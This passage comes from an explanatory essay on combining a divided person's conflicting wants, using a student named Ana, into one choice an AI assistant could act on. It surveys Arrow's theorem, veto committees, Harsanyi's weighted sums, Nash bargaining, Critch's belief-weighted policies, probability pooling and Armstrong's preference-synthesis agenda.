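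The theorem can still apply to Ana. Her assistant has to handle many evenings with different options, and Morreau proved a version of the theorem that applies when criteria rank different sets of options in enough different ways. The developer's problem is harder because one rule has to serve millions of people. Binder gives this as a reason to keep the unrestricted domain, since a procedure meant for anyone has to handle very different combinations of identities.

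The assistant could instead look for options on which a majority vote among the parts wouldn't produce a cycle. Suppose it asks Ana how many hours she wants to study. Ambition wants three, fatigue wants one because it would ease tomorrow's load, and attachment wants none. If each part likes a number less the further it is from its favourite, one hour beats every other number in a majority vote. Ambition and fatigue prefer it to anything shorter, and attachment and fatigue prefer it to anything longer. In general, majority voting can't produce a cycle when the options lie on a shared line and each voter likes them less the further they are in either direction from a favourite. There is some evidence that discussion moves groups towards preferences like these. But choosing the number of hours doesn't decide whether Ana spends the rest of the evening with her friend.

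### Whether one part may rule

Non-dictatorship may look like the easiest of Arrow's conditions to drop when the voters are parts of one person. A political dictator wrongs the people he overrules, but if Ana has resolved never to drink again and that resolution always wins, it is much less clear that she has wronged anyone. Frankfurt's rule that a disowned desire gets no place in a person's priorities would even give some parts no vote at all.

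But Arrow's dictator is extreme, because its preference always wins, however slight, and the other parts matter only when it is indifferent. If fatigue ruled Ana, she would skip her friend's wedding for a slightly better nap. Morreau makes a similar point about science. Even scientists who care about accuracy above everything shouldn't let fit to the data decide which theory to accept, because an overcomplicated theory will also fit the errors in the data. They get more accurate theories by balancing fit against simplicity. Similarly, Ana would probably hurt her career if ambition chose all her evenings, since she would soon be too tired to study well.

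Arrow's definition of a dictator also includes parts that have no power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, who adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three, the two of them always form a majority, so Zelig meets the definition though he leads nobody. A verbal self that endorsed whatever had already won inside Ana would look like a dictator in the same way. Even if her words always matched her actions, an assistant couldn't tell from that whether her verbal self was in charge.

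Dividing power more evenly has drawbacks too. Binder allows an identity to have no view about some options. For example, someone's identity as a musician may not rank two pension plans. Under slightly altered versions of Arrow's conditions, one identity is a dictator, and the person has no preference wherever that identity has no view, even if other identities do. If we also require power to be spread a little more widely, no rule can guarantee preferences without cycles. Binder avoids both results by requiring some minimal consistency among the identities, which a deeply divided person may not have.

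### Whether strengths can be compared inside one brain

Arrow considered only rules that use rankings because he thought it was meaningless to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers something does not escape the theorem unless the measurements can be compared between people.

Parts of one person seem more able than separate people to meet this requirement, because they share a body and brain-scanning studies suggest a common signal of value. But that signal tracks what a person will choose, so at best it measures how strongly each want influences her. An assistant that used it to weigh Ana's parts would defer to the part with the most influence.

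Strength of preference could also be measured by ratings, response times or willingness to pay. Gerasimou (2019) builds these into a general model in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*. If Ana would pay £20 to see her friend, that amount reflects her attachment weighed against everything else she cares about. To find out how much she would pay from attachment alone, we would first have to separate her overall preference into its parts.

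Grades need less than full measurement. Suppose each part grades each option:

| | Ambition | Attachment | Fatigue | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Excellent | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Friend | Acceptable | Excellent | Terrible | Acceptable |
| Rest | Poor | Good | Excellent | Good |

These grades agree with the original rankings, but ranking the options by their middle grade puts rest first, with no cycle. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this way around the theorem, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left out grading. The method works only if the parts mean roughly the same thing by "good". If fatigue grades any chance to lie down as excellent while ambition gives that grade only to a first-class degree, the grades may carry no more information than the rankings did, and a result close to Arrow's applies again. Ana can at least try to apply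 one standard to all three parts, but she would be doing the grading herself, and she might grade differently at 11.30.

### Machines with competing modules

Engineers face the same problem when they build a learning agent out of modules with separate goals. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas proved an Arrow-like result for such agents in 2006. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that the rule for choosing the agent's action should work for any set of modules, respect unanimity and independence, and not let one module always win. Multiplying all of one module's scores by a constant should also leave the choice unchanged, because different engineers may use different scales. With three or more actions, no rule meets all of these requirements.

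Simpkins and Isbell tested what happens when modules score moves on different scales. They simulated a rabbit on a five-by-five grid, with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. One agent added up the modules' scores for each move, much as Dulberg and colleagues' agents did. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, this agent settled at clearly lower performance because it put avoiding the wolf ahead of eating. A second agent had an arbitrator that learned which module should choose the next move in each situation. Its performance didn't suffer, because the arbitrator never compared the modules' scores.

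Bhat and colleagues had called for such a "benevolent dictator". But the arbitrator needs a reward function, and Simpkins and Isbell gave it the same score they used to judge the agents, which was 1 for eating, 0.5 for surviving a step and 0 for meeting the wolf. An engineer can decide what is good for a simulated rabbit, but to build the same arbitrator for Ana, someone would have to know what is good for her as a whole, which is what the vote was supposed to find out.

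### A committee where every part has a veto

One can also drop the economist's requirement of a complete ranking. Allan Gibbard studied rules that keep Arrow's other conditions but allow A to tie with B and B with C while A beats C. He found that they always create an oligarchy, a group whose members prevail when they agree and can each block what they oppose. If the group includes every part of the person, each part has a veto.

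Wentworth's committee works much like this. In *Why Subagents?*, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, each regardless of whether the other topping is there. The committee accepts a swap only if it makes neither member worse off. It will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. It won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni, since one member would lose. An indifferent agent would accept either swap, but the committee keeps whichever topping it has.

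The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, and they also depend on the trades it has already made. If nobody offers a pizza with both toppings, a committee that starts with a plain one ends up with whichever topping it is offered first. But nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of trades. It accepts no swap that makes either member worse off, so it never pays to return to a pizza it gave up. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, provided it has enough members. He later found that members could do better by making contracts with one another, which would turn the committee into a single maximiser.

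On Ana's Saturday, the veto rule removes the cycle by blocking every change. Attachment vetoes any move from the friend to study, ambition vetoes any move from study to rest, and every other change also has an opponent. Ana therefore sticks with whatever she was doing or had planned when the assistant asked. Fatigue prevails if she was on the sofa, and ambition prevails if the assistant had already put a study session in her calendar. The starting point now determines the outcome, as the order of votes did before.

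A unanimity requirement can also be impossible to meet. In *Fairness for multi-self agents*, Bade and Segal-Halevi (2023) call a division of goods unambiguously fair if every self of every person would find it fair. They show that in some larger economies, no efficient division is envy-free for every self.

People change course even while part of them objects, so the rule probably doesn't describe them well. When Ana sets the block at six and lifts it at 11.30, at least one of those changes must have gone through over an objection, unless her wants themselves changed. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that a majority or plurality of subagents is more likely to decide what reaches consciousness. Another replied that some parts may be strong enough to block a particular decision, and that if we ignore the rest, the mind looks like a committee with vetoes. This fits more of Ana's behaviour,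 but only if the parts that hold vetoes can change from one decision to the next.

### Counting attachment twice

The assistant also has to decide how many parts get a vote. Attachment might really be two parts, loyalty to this friend and a dread of being alone, which happen to rank the three options in the same way. Giving each of them a vote changes the result, and so does splitting one of the other parts:

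| Part counted twice | Study v friend | Friend v rest | Rest v study | Unbeaten option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 | None |
| Attachment | 2–2 | 3–1 | 3–1 | Friend |
| Ambition | 3–1 | 3–1 | 2–2 | Study |
| Fatigue | 3–1 | 2–2 | 3–1 | Rest |

With attachment split, the friend beats rest and ties with study, while rest beats study, so the cycle is gone and only the friend is unbeaten. Splitting ambition or fatigue instead makes that part's favourite the only unbeaten option. Ana's wants are the same in every row, and her behaviour doesn't determine how many parts she has. An assistant that used this vote could give her any of the three evenings by describing her slightly differently, and it could defend each description.

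The veto rule doesn't have this fault, because a second attachment part would block only what the first already blocks. But a part with a different ranking can only add vetoes, so the more such parts the assistant divides Ana into, the harder it becomes for her to change anything.

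## Weighted sums and bargains between parts

A vote records which options each part prefers but not by how much. Suppose the assistant could also score the strength of each want on Ana's free Saturday, from 0 to 10:

| | Study | Friend | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Attachment | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Fatigue | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 13 | 15 | 14 |

These scores fit the rankings that produced a cycle when the parts voted, but the sums have a clear winner, and Ana sees her friend. If we double ambition's scores, the sums become 23, 20 and 14, and she studies. Yet ambition still ranks the options the same way and would accept the same gambles. Anyone who adds up the scores therefore has to explain why adding is right and why the parts should share this scale.

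### Harsanyi's argument for adding

John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He was writing about societies, but we can restate his argument for the parts of a person. It assumes that each part's preferences over gambles obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the overall judgement about what Ana should do obeys them too. It also assumes that if every part is indifferent between two gambles, the overall judgement ranks them equally. As Mongin (1994) states the theorem, the overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus a constant.

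Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Their version uses a slightly stronger assumption, which also lets a prospect win if it is better for one part and no worse for the others. Suppose the assistant could arrange an evening that fully satisfies ambition, attachment, both or neither, and that it has two coins. With one coin, heads satisfies both parts and tails satisfies neither. With the other, heads satisfies only ambition and tails only attachment. Each part has a 50% chance of being satisfied whichever coin the assistant tosses, so the two tosses must be equally good overall:

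½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(ambition only) + ½V(attachment only)

If we set V(neither) at zero, V(both) equals V(ambition only) plus V(attachment only). A similar argument applies to partial satisfaction. Ambition's score of 5 for seeing the friend means it is indifferent between that evening and an even chance of its best and worst evenings. When no other part is affected, the overall judgement must agree with ambition, so it gives that evening half the value of fully satisfying ambition.

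A rule that isn't a weighted sum can therefore go against every part. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to an AI that would act for all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better.) The post warns that an AI with an extra term for equality might choose something that everybody thinks is worse.

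The assumptions are open to dispute. A coin toss between resting and seeing her friend gives both fatigue and attachment a chance, and some people would call that fairer than either evening for certain. But expected utility theory never ranks a toss above both of its results. This objection is serious when the parties are people, who can complain of unfair treatment, but weaker when they are a tired body and a fondness for a friend. A bigger difficulty for Ana is that her parts can have utilities in this sense only if they have attitudes to gambles. Ambition might have such attitudes, if it can plan, but it is hard to say what odds fatigue would accept.

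Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The theorem's numbers describe choices between gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life is going. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem, but their key step is to assume that a utilitarian ranking of riskless options can be extended to gambles. For Ana, this would mean already knowing how to compare her parts.

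### Choosing a common scale

Harsanyi's theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't specify them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can build any weights into the parts' scales and then add the utilities. Both the sums of 13, 15 and 14 and the sums of 23, 20 and 14 are consistent with the theorem.

The table uses a common convention, giving each part's worst option 0 and its best option 10. This makes the result depend on which other options are available. Suppose Ana also gets an invitation to a reunion of old friends. Attachment would give it 20 on its original scale, and the other parts would give it 0. To fit attachment's scores between 0 and 10 again, we halve them, so seeing the friend falls to 5 and resting to 2. The sums are now 13 for study, 10 for the friend, 12 for rest and 10 for the reunion. Ana now studies because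 of an invitation she turns down, even though no part has changed its mind about the other evenings.

The assistant could avoid this by fixing each scale once, using the best and worst outcomes that Ana might ever face. But a part that cares very strongly about a few rare events would then have almost no influence on an ordinary Saturday.

### Nash's bargain

In 1950, John Nash proposed a way around the problem of scales. He imagined parties who can make a deal and who each get some fallback if they fail. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. He showed that it is the only solution that wastes no possible gains, treats identically placed parties alike, ignores changes of scale, and stays the same when deals the parties would have rejected become unavailable.

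If the parts decide one Saturday for certain, every option gives some part a score of 0, so every product is zero. But they can bargain over many Saturdays. Let s, f and r be the shares of evenings that Ana spends studying, with her friend and resting. If each part's fallback is 0, Nash's solution maximises:

(10s + 5f) × (10f + 4r) × (3s + 10r)

The best division gives about 0.23 of Ana's Saturdays to study, 0.39 to her friend and 0.37 to rest, or roughly 12, 21 and 19 Saturdays a year. Ambition then gets an average of 4.3 points an evening, attachment 5.4 and fatigue 4.4. If Ana followed the original sums and saw her friend every week, ambition would get 5, attachment 10 and fatigue 0. Doubling ambition's scores doubles the product for every division, so the best division stays the same.

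No one who maximises a weighted sum can have the bargain as their unique favourite. If we weight ambition by 0.36, attachment by 0.29 and fatigue by 0.35, all three evenings score about 4.7, and so does every mixture of them. With any other balance of weights, at least one evening would score lower than another. A commenter on the CEV post gave a starker example. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90% turned into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Both would rather settle it by coin toss than fight, but an AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting has to prefer the coin toss to either certain outcome.

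Another commenter suggested tossing the coin first and then building an AI that wants only paperclips or only staples. The first commenter replied that such an AI wouldn't reflect what the two agents jointly wanted. Ana is in a better position than the two agents because she has another Saturday next week, so her parts can take turns.

Nash's solution still depends on how many parts the assistant thinks Ana has. If the assistant treats loyalty to the friend and dread of being alone as separate parts with identical scores, attachment's factor appears twice in the product. The best division is then two thirds with the friend, one third resting and no study. The assistant could prevent this by giving each part a weight and dividing that weight whenever it splits the part, but then it would have to choose the weights.

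### What happens if the parts don't agree

The fallback is usually easy to describe when the parties are separate. If a couple can't agree on the instructions for a household robot, they can buy one each. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, treats these outside options as the first thing missing from his own theory of shared machines. Ana's parts have only one body and can't leave, so the assistant has to decide what failure to agree would mean. Its choice has a large effect:

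| If the parts don't agree | Fallback for ambition, attachment, fatigue | Study | Friend | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana does nothing that any part values | 0, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| She slumps on the sofa | 0, 0, 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| The parts take equal turns | 5, 4.7, 4.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If indecision leaves Ana on the sofa, fatigue gets something even without a deal, so Nash's solution gives it almost two thirds of her evenings. If the parts would otherwise take equal turns, bargaining changes nothing, because any change from equal turns makes at least one part worse off.

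If the fallback is whatever Ana would do without the assistant, no part of her could complain that the assistant had harmed it, but whichever part already has the most power is protected. Commenters on the CEV post raised the same problem about people, with the example of a kidnapper who would be worse off if his captive went free. Without help, a person with scrupulosity might spend hours every night repeating prayers. With that as the fallback, the assistant would have to compensate the fearful part of her before it could help her stop.

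Critch adds that a party has a reason to exaggerate its fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. A part that plans might learn that stalling gets it a better offer. The assistant should be wary of any fallback that rewards a part for its ability to stall Ana, and this is a reason to set every part's fallback to zero. Zero isn't neutral either, because it stands for each part's worst evening and so depends on which evenings are on the list.

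### Contracts between members with a veto

John Wentworth first modelled a divided agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that such members would do better to sign a contract. They illustrate this with two people choosing a pizza:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
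| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The pair get random offers to swap their pizza, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John could promise to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each promise affects 10% of cases. Each man then loses 0.1 points on average from his own promise and gains 0.2 from the other's. They get anchovy as often as before, but 10% of the mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni. The two promises also complete the pair's ranking, so that together they behave like one agent who prefers sausage to pepperoni, pepperoni to anchovy, anchovy to mushroom and mushroom to cheese. Because offers may not arrive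 equally often, Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, with odds that keep the amount of anchovy constant.

They claim that this works whenever both members prefer one option to another and disagree about how some third option compares with each of those two, and that members would keep gaining from new contracts until the committee had become a single utility maximiser. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list its weak points. It assumes that members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts, and that they have the same beliefs about which offers will come. What a pizza is worth to them may also change as time runs out or as they learn more about the offers.

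Ana's Saturday doesn't meet the condition for a gain, because her parts disagree about every pair of options. A contract could help if she also had an option that every part liked less than studying at home, such as studying with a headache in a noisy café.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that members don't need a complete ranking to avoid waste. They could follow a rule he calls Caprice, which forbids any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for one. Otherwise, they can choose arbitrarily. A committee that knows about both swaps in advance would go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without any contract. Wentworth replied that members who plan ahead may still not know which offers they will get. Another commenter thought that the arbitrary choices Caprice allows would gradually complete the committee's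 ranking anyway, and Thornley answered that this might take very long or never finish. Ana's Saturdays are similar, so her parts could often foresee their options as Thornley requires.

Even a beneficial agreement between parts needs enforcement. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, who studies agents as coalitions of goals, asks what would make such an agreement binding when a later self is under pressure to break it. He suggests that a self that breaks its predecessors' promises has no reason to expect its successors to keep its own. This is close to Ainslie's bargain between successive selves, and Ana's record of lifting blocks suggests that such bargains often fail. Her assistant could enforce the agreement if she had told it to.

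### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, with no separate utility function. An agent favours the outcomes it makes likely. The paper compares two ways of combining the agents' probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its agent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they add up to 1. Since an agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, logarithmic pooling amounts to adding the agents' weighted utilities, as Harsanyi did.

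Suppose Ana can study alone, see her friend, or study with her friend. Left to itself, each part would produce the evenings below, and the two parts have equal weight:

| | Study alone | See friend | Study together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Attachment | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

Lee and colleagues measure how well a part does by the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to what happens, so a score closer to zero is better. Ambition and Attachment each score −0.36 alone, −0.45 under linear pooling and −0.32 under logarithmic pooling, so logarithmic pooling makes both parts better off.

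Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can make every member better off, but only if there are at least three outcomes. At 11.30, when the assistant can only keep or lift the block, two parts that assign different probabilities to the outcomes can't both gain. If it can also offer videos at nine, they might both gain. For some groups, no choice of weights makes every member better off.

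The theory also bears on how finely to divide a person. If a part is split and its pieces share its weight in the right way, the pool doesn't change, so the assistant can't shift the outcome just by counting attachment twice. But a part can gain from joining the pool while one of its pieces loses. Any set of probabilities can also be factorised into any number of distinct parts, so factorising doesn't show which parts are real.

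"Better off" has an odd meaning here, because Ambition would score −0.11 if Ana always studied with her friend, which is higher than its score under its own probabilities. Much of its gain from pooling comes from Ana more consistently choosing an evening it already favoured, and it could have achieved that alone. The theorems concern the probabilities a neural network produces, so for people the theory is at most an analogy. Lee and colleagues also warn that the components need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network.

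### Rewarding the part that predicts best

Harsanyi's fixed weights assume that everybody has the same beliefs. In Critch's example of what happens when they don't, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet.

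Critch's theorem covers any sequence of decisions. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off, by each party's own expectations. Critch proved that such a policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine then observed. When the parties share all their beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. A later version of the paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), keeps the result.

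Suppose the part of Ana that wants videos thinks a late night has a 20% chance of leaving her tired, and the part that wants sleep thinks the chance is 60%. If they start with equal weights, the sleep part has three times the weight of the video part after one tired morning, and 27 times the weight after three in a row. The video part would have accepted this arrangement at the start, because it expected its own forecast to be more accurate.

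Critch suggests that someone who roughly follows such a policy might feel, when their priorities change, that they have found the answer to a moral question. After a bad week, Ana might say she has realised how much sleep matters. But her tired mornings are evidence about the effects of late nights, and they don't show that the pleasure of watching videos is worth less.

Kulveit and Hadshar call Critch's result a partial solution but "somewhat cruel", because a part's values could disappear just for being paired with poor predictions. They imagine parts that have limited computing power and must divide it between predicting the world and working out what they value. A part whose wants are easy to measure would then have more left for prediction. Even a small advantage in prediction compounds quickly. If one part assigns 70% probability to what actually happens each time and another assigns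 60%, the first part's weight relative to the second's grows about a hundredfold over 30 predictions.

They see a similar problem in letting parts trade in a market. The natural currency would be computation, so values that take less computation would get a larger share, or complicated values would come under pressure to become simpler.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo expects that slower parts could keep more influence than this suggests. Even "dumb" subagents might hold on to influence they secured before the others became intelligent, as his own childhood goals still affect what he does. He adds that honouring the wishes of past selves becomes easier as an agent gains resources. This depends on whether the agreements last, which he leaves open.

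Ana's parts also have less reason to bet against each other than two nations sharing an AI. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which he says is unrealistic when one has information the other lacks. Ana's assistant can show her how she felt after each of the last 20 late nights. If the part that wants videos comes to expect tired mornings too, the bet ends, and the assistant has no reason to reduce that part's weight for having been wrong.

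## Armstrong's proposal to combine partial preferences into one utility function

Stuart Armstrong tried to specify every step from the single comparisons a person makes in her head to one utility function. Voting, adding and bargaining start later, from parts that already have rankings or scores. He published the plan in 2019 as Research Agenda v0.9 and defended it in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He gave it about a 10% chance of leading to a safe and friendly AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other methods.

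### Partial preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't identify what someone wants, so Armstrong looked for wants in people's mental models instead. A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes inside such a model, between two situations (or occasionally a few) that differ in only one respect. Ana has one when she pictures tomorrow's meeting and thinks she would rather be alert in it than half asleep. She has another when she thinks it would be nicer to see the next episode than to miss it. Each preference has a weight, which is how strongly she feels about it.

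Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as Ana's preferences is a normative assumption. His main argument for it is that people who misstate what they want usually know it, because their words differ from what they are picturing. The assumption suits a divided person because it doesn't require her comparisons to agree. But it doesn't help choose between Ana's brother and her friend. If she pictures her mother's disapproval at six and winces, that is also a partial preference, and the procedure has to give it some weight.

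At any moment a person is making very few comparisons, so Armstrong also counts those she would make if asked a short question. He calls this a one-step hypothetical because it takes her only one step from her present state of mind. An example is "If you had no meeting tomorrow, would you still want the block?" Asking the same question after a ten-minute talk on sleep wouldn't count, because the talk could create the preference the assistant is looking for. Restricting the AI to short questions limits the power it gets from choosing them, but a short question can still favour one part of Ana.

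The procedure aims to capture a person's preferences at one time or over a short period. Armstrong accepts that a shorter period gives more influence to passing urges, and that a longer one leaves more room for preferences to drift or for someone to manipulate them. The choice might matter little for most people, but for Ana a ten-minute period would produce one utility function at six and the opposite one at 11.30, so the assistant would need a period of at least a day.

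### From comparisons to scores

The AI first has to work out what the concepts in Ana's mental models refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposes testing candidate meanings by what they predict. If a researcher thinks a pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the researcher is wrong. By the same test, if Ana's concept of rest is as active after a quiet hour of videos as after a night's sleep, that would support her friend's view. Nobody can yet run this test on concepts as subtle as Ana's, and Armstrong expected better neuroscience to help. Until then, he would rely on what people say when they have no reason to hide what they think.

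Next, machine-learning software groups similar comparisons and generalises them. Wanting to be alert in the meeting and wanting enough energy to cook might both go into a preference for being rested. The software then extends each preference to every situation, without bringing in anything else the person cares about. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley could become a general aversion to violence and theft.

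The answers in a group will rarely fit together exactly. Suppose Ana is considering three evenings: an early night, an hour of videos at nine followed by bed at eleven, and videos until 12.30. Thinking only about rest, she puts the early night 3 points ahead of the hour at nine, and the hour at nine 9 points ahead of the late night. These answers imply a gap of 12 between the early night and the late night, but when she compares those two directly, she says 9. A least-squares fit spreads the 3-point error evenly and makes the gaps 2, 8 and 10, so the three evenings score 10, 8 and 0 for rest.

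Preferences measured on different scales can't simply be added. Armstrong found no rescaling method with all the properties he wanted, and in 2019 he was using one that gives the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. Ana's scores for rest average 6, so they become 1, 0.5 and −1.5. The AI then multiplies each preference by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. He suggests that someone with both altruistic and murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

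### Ana's evenings, with numbers

Armstrong treats preferences about oneself differently from preferences about the world. Wanting somebody to understand black holes is a world preference, and wanting to understand them oneself is an identity preference. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so by default he combines them with a smoothed minimum, which depends mostly on the least satisfied one, so that a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

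Suppose Ana has two world preferences. She wants tomorrow's meeting to go well, which depends on how rested she is, and she wants an entertaining evening. She also has two identity preferences. She wants to be someone who keeps to her plans and someone who sets her own bedtime instead of obeying her mother. The weights and scores below are invented, and the example uses a strict minimum to keep the arithmetic simple.

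| | Weight | Early night | Videos at nine | Videos until 12.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good meeting | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Entertaining evening | 3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Keeps to her plans | – | 1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Sets her own bedtime | – | −1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lower of the two identity scores | 1 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| **Total** | | −1.65 | 0.65 | −1.25 |

Videos at nine come first, and staying up late comes second. But Ana also has a meta-preference, which is a preference about her preferences. She would like her appetite for entertainment to count for less. In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below it. If this one has a strength of 0.5, it reduces the weight of an entertaining evening from 3 to 2.5. The totals become 0.75 for videos at nine, −1.25 for the early night and −1.75 for the late night, so the early night moves up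 to second.

The meta-preference makes no difference until nine o'clock, because the assistant should suggest the videos at nine either way. By 11.30 that option has gone, and the assistant would keep the block only because of the meta-preference.

Meta-preferences can be about other meta-preferences. Armstrong requires them to be ordered so that each refers only to those below it, and the AI applies them from the top down. Suppose Ana also wants any wish she holds out of shame to count for less, and shame is behind her wish to care less about entertainment. If the higher meta-preference cuts the strength of the lower one from 0.5 to 0.1, the weight of an entertaining evening falls only to 2.9. The late night again ranks above the early one, so the assistant lifts the block.

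In Armstrong's proposal, a preference about other preferences doesn't automatically override them. He says that a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This avoids part of Watson's objection to Frankfurt, because a meta-preference has no special authority beyond its strength. It still has a special role, because it changes how much other preferences count instead of competing with them. Armstrong gives it that role because he thinks people care about their meta-preferences in this way.

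Meta-preferences about the procedure itself are at the top of the order. In Armstrong's worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins, and the strength of each of its preferences varies with how the question is worded. One of its meta-preferences reduces each preference's weight by the amount it varies. Ana might like that rule, since it would give less weight to preferences she has only when asked in a particular way.

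### Why he wants a utility function

Armstrong admits that people don't have utility functions, but he wants the AI to have one, mainly because he thinks other kinds of goals are unstable. Someone with inconsistent preferences may swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then stop when she notices that she is going in a circle, so what she ends up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects people and AI systems to correct such inconsistencies as they get better at changing their own minds, and the corrections could take their values in a direction that nobody chose. He would rather settle the function deliberately at the start. Engineers can also move a utility function from one agent or situation to another more easily than other kinds of goals.

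His interviewer suggested that a person might want her preferences to depend on the order in which she meets things. Armstrong answered that a utility function can include that, and can represent a strict moral rule by giving 1 to obeying it and 0 to breaking it. This flexibility makes the requirement of a single utility function less restrictive than it sounds, but also weakens the case for it. A function that represented Ana's nightly reversals would be stable and would leave her as divided as before. The stability Armstrong wants comes from fixing the weights, which helps Ana only if they are the right weights.

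Others doubt that the result should be a utility function at all. A commenter on the agenda gave the example of a robot that should let people correct it. That requirement concerns how the robot makes decisions, and an engineer would have to translate it into scores for states of the world, possibly making an error each time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to theories of alignment that treat preferences as basic and maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality. A commenter on *A theory of human values* was unsure about forcing a person's basic preferences into a utility function when she has no meta-preference for doing so. Ana may want a good night's sleep and a good evening without wanting to rank the two consistently.

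### Constructing an answer instead of finding one

Some philosophers believe that each person has a correct set of values that can be discovered. Armstrong thinks it would be dangerous to rely on this, because none of them has an effective method for finding those values. His procedure instead constructs the utility function, and he tries to state every choice involved so that others can criticise it. So when the assistant says that videos at nine come first, it is reporting the result of a method, and Ana has no truer ranking that could confirm or refute it.

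The method still corrects some mistakes. If a man wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the AI will keep his wishes for happiness and respect and steer him away from the relationship. But the method doesn't correct bad values, so a cruel person's utility function will include cruel preferences. Armstrong leaves combining different people's utility functions to a later stage, where he would consider removing the wish to harm others.

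Armstrong also rejects the popular idea of letting people improve their values until they fully endorse them. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate, becomes so, and then wants to be more compassionate still. After enough rounds he values insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally he gets rid of people because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original would be horrified. Armstrong prefers a messier result that stays near the person's starting values. This suits Ana, who asked for help with her evenings, not for a change of character.

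### Protection against disasters

Armstrong's first protection is to include all of a person's preferences. If combining Ana's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth somehow produced a plan that killed everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would also be in the sum and would push the result away from that plan. He is also wary of simplifying, since he thinks losing a real preference is worse than having an untidy function. He gives less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations, and slightly penalizes such situations when they are ambiguous. The system's designers can also check the final function before anyone uses it.

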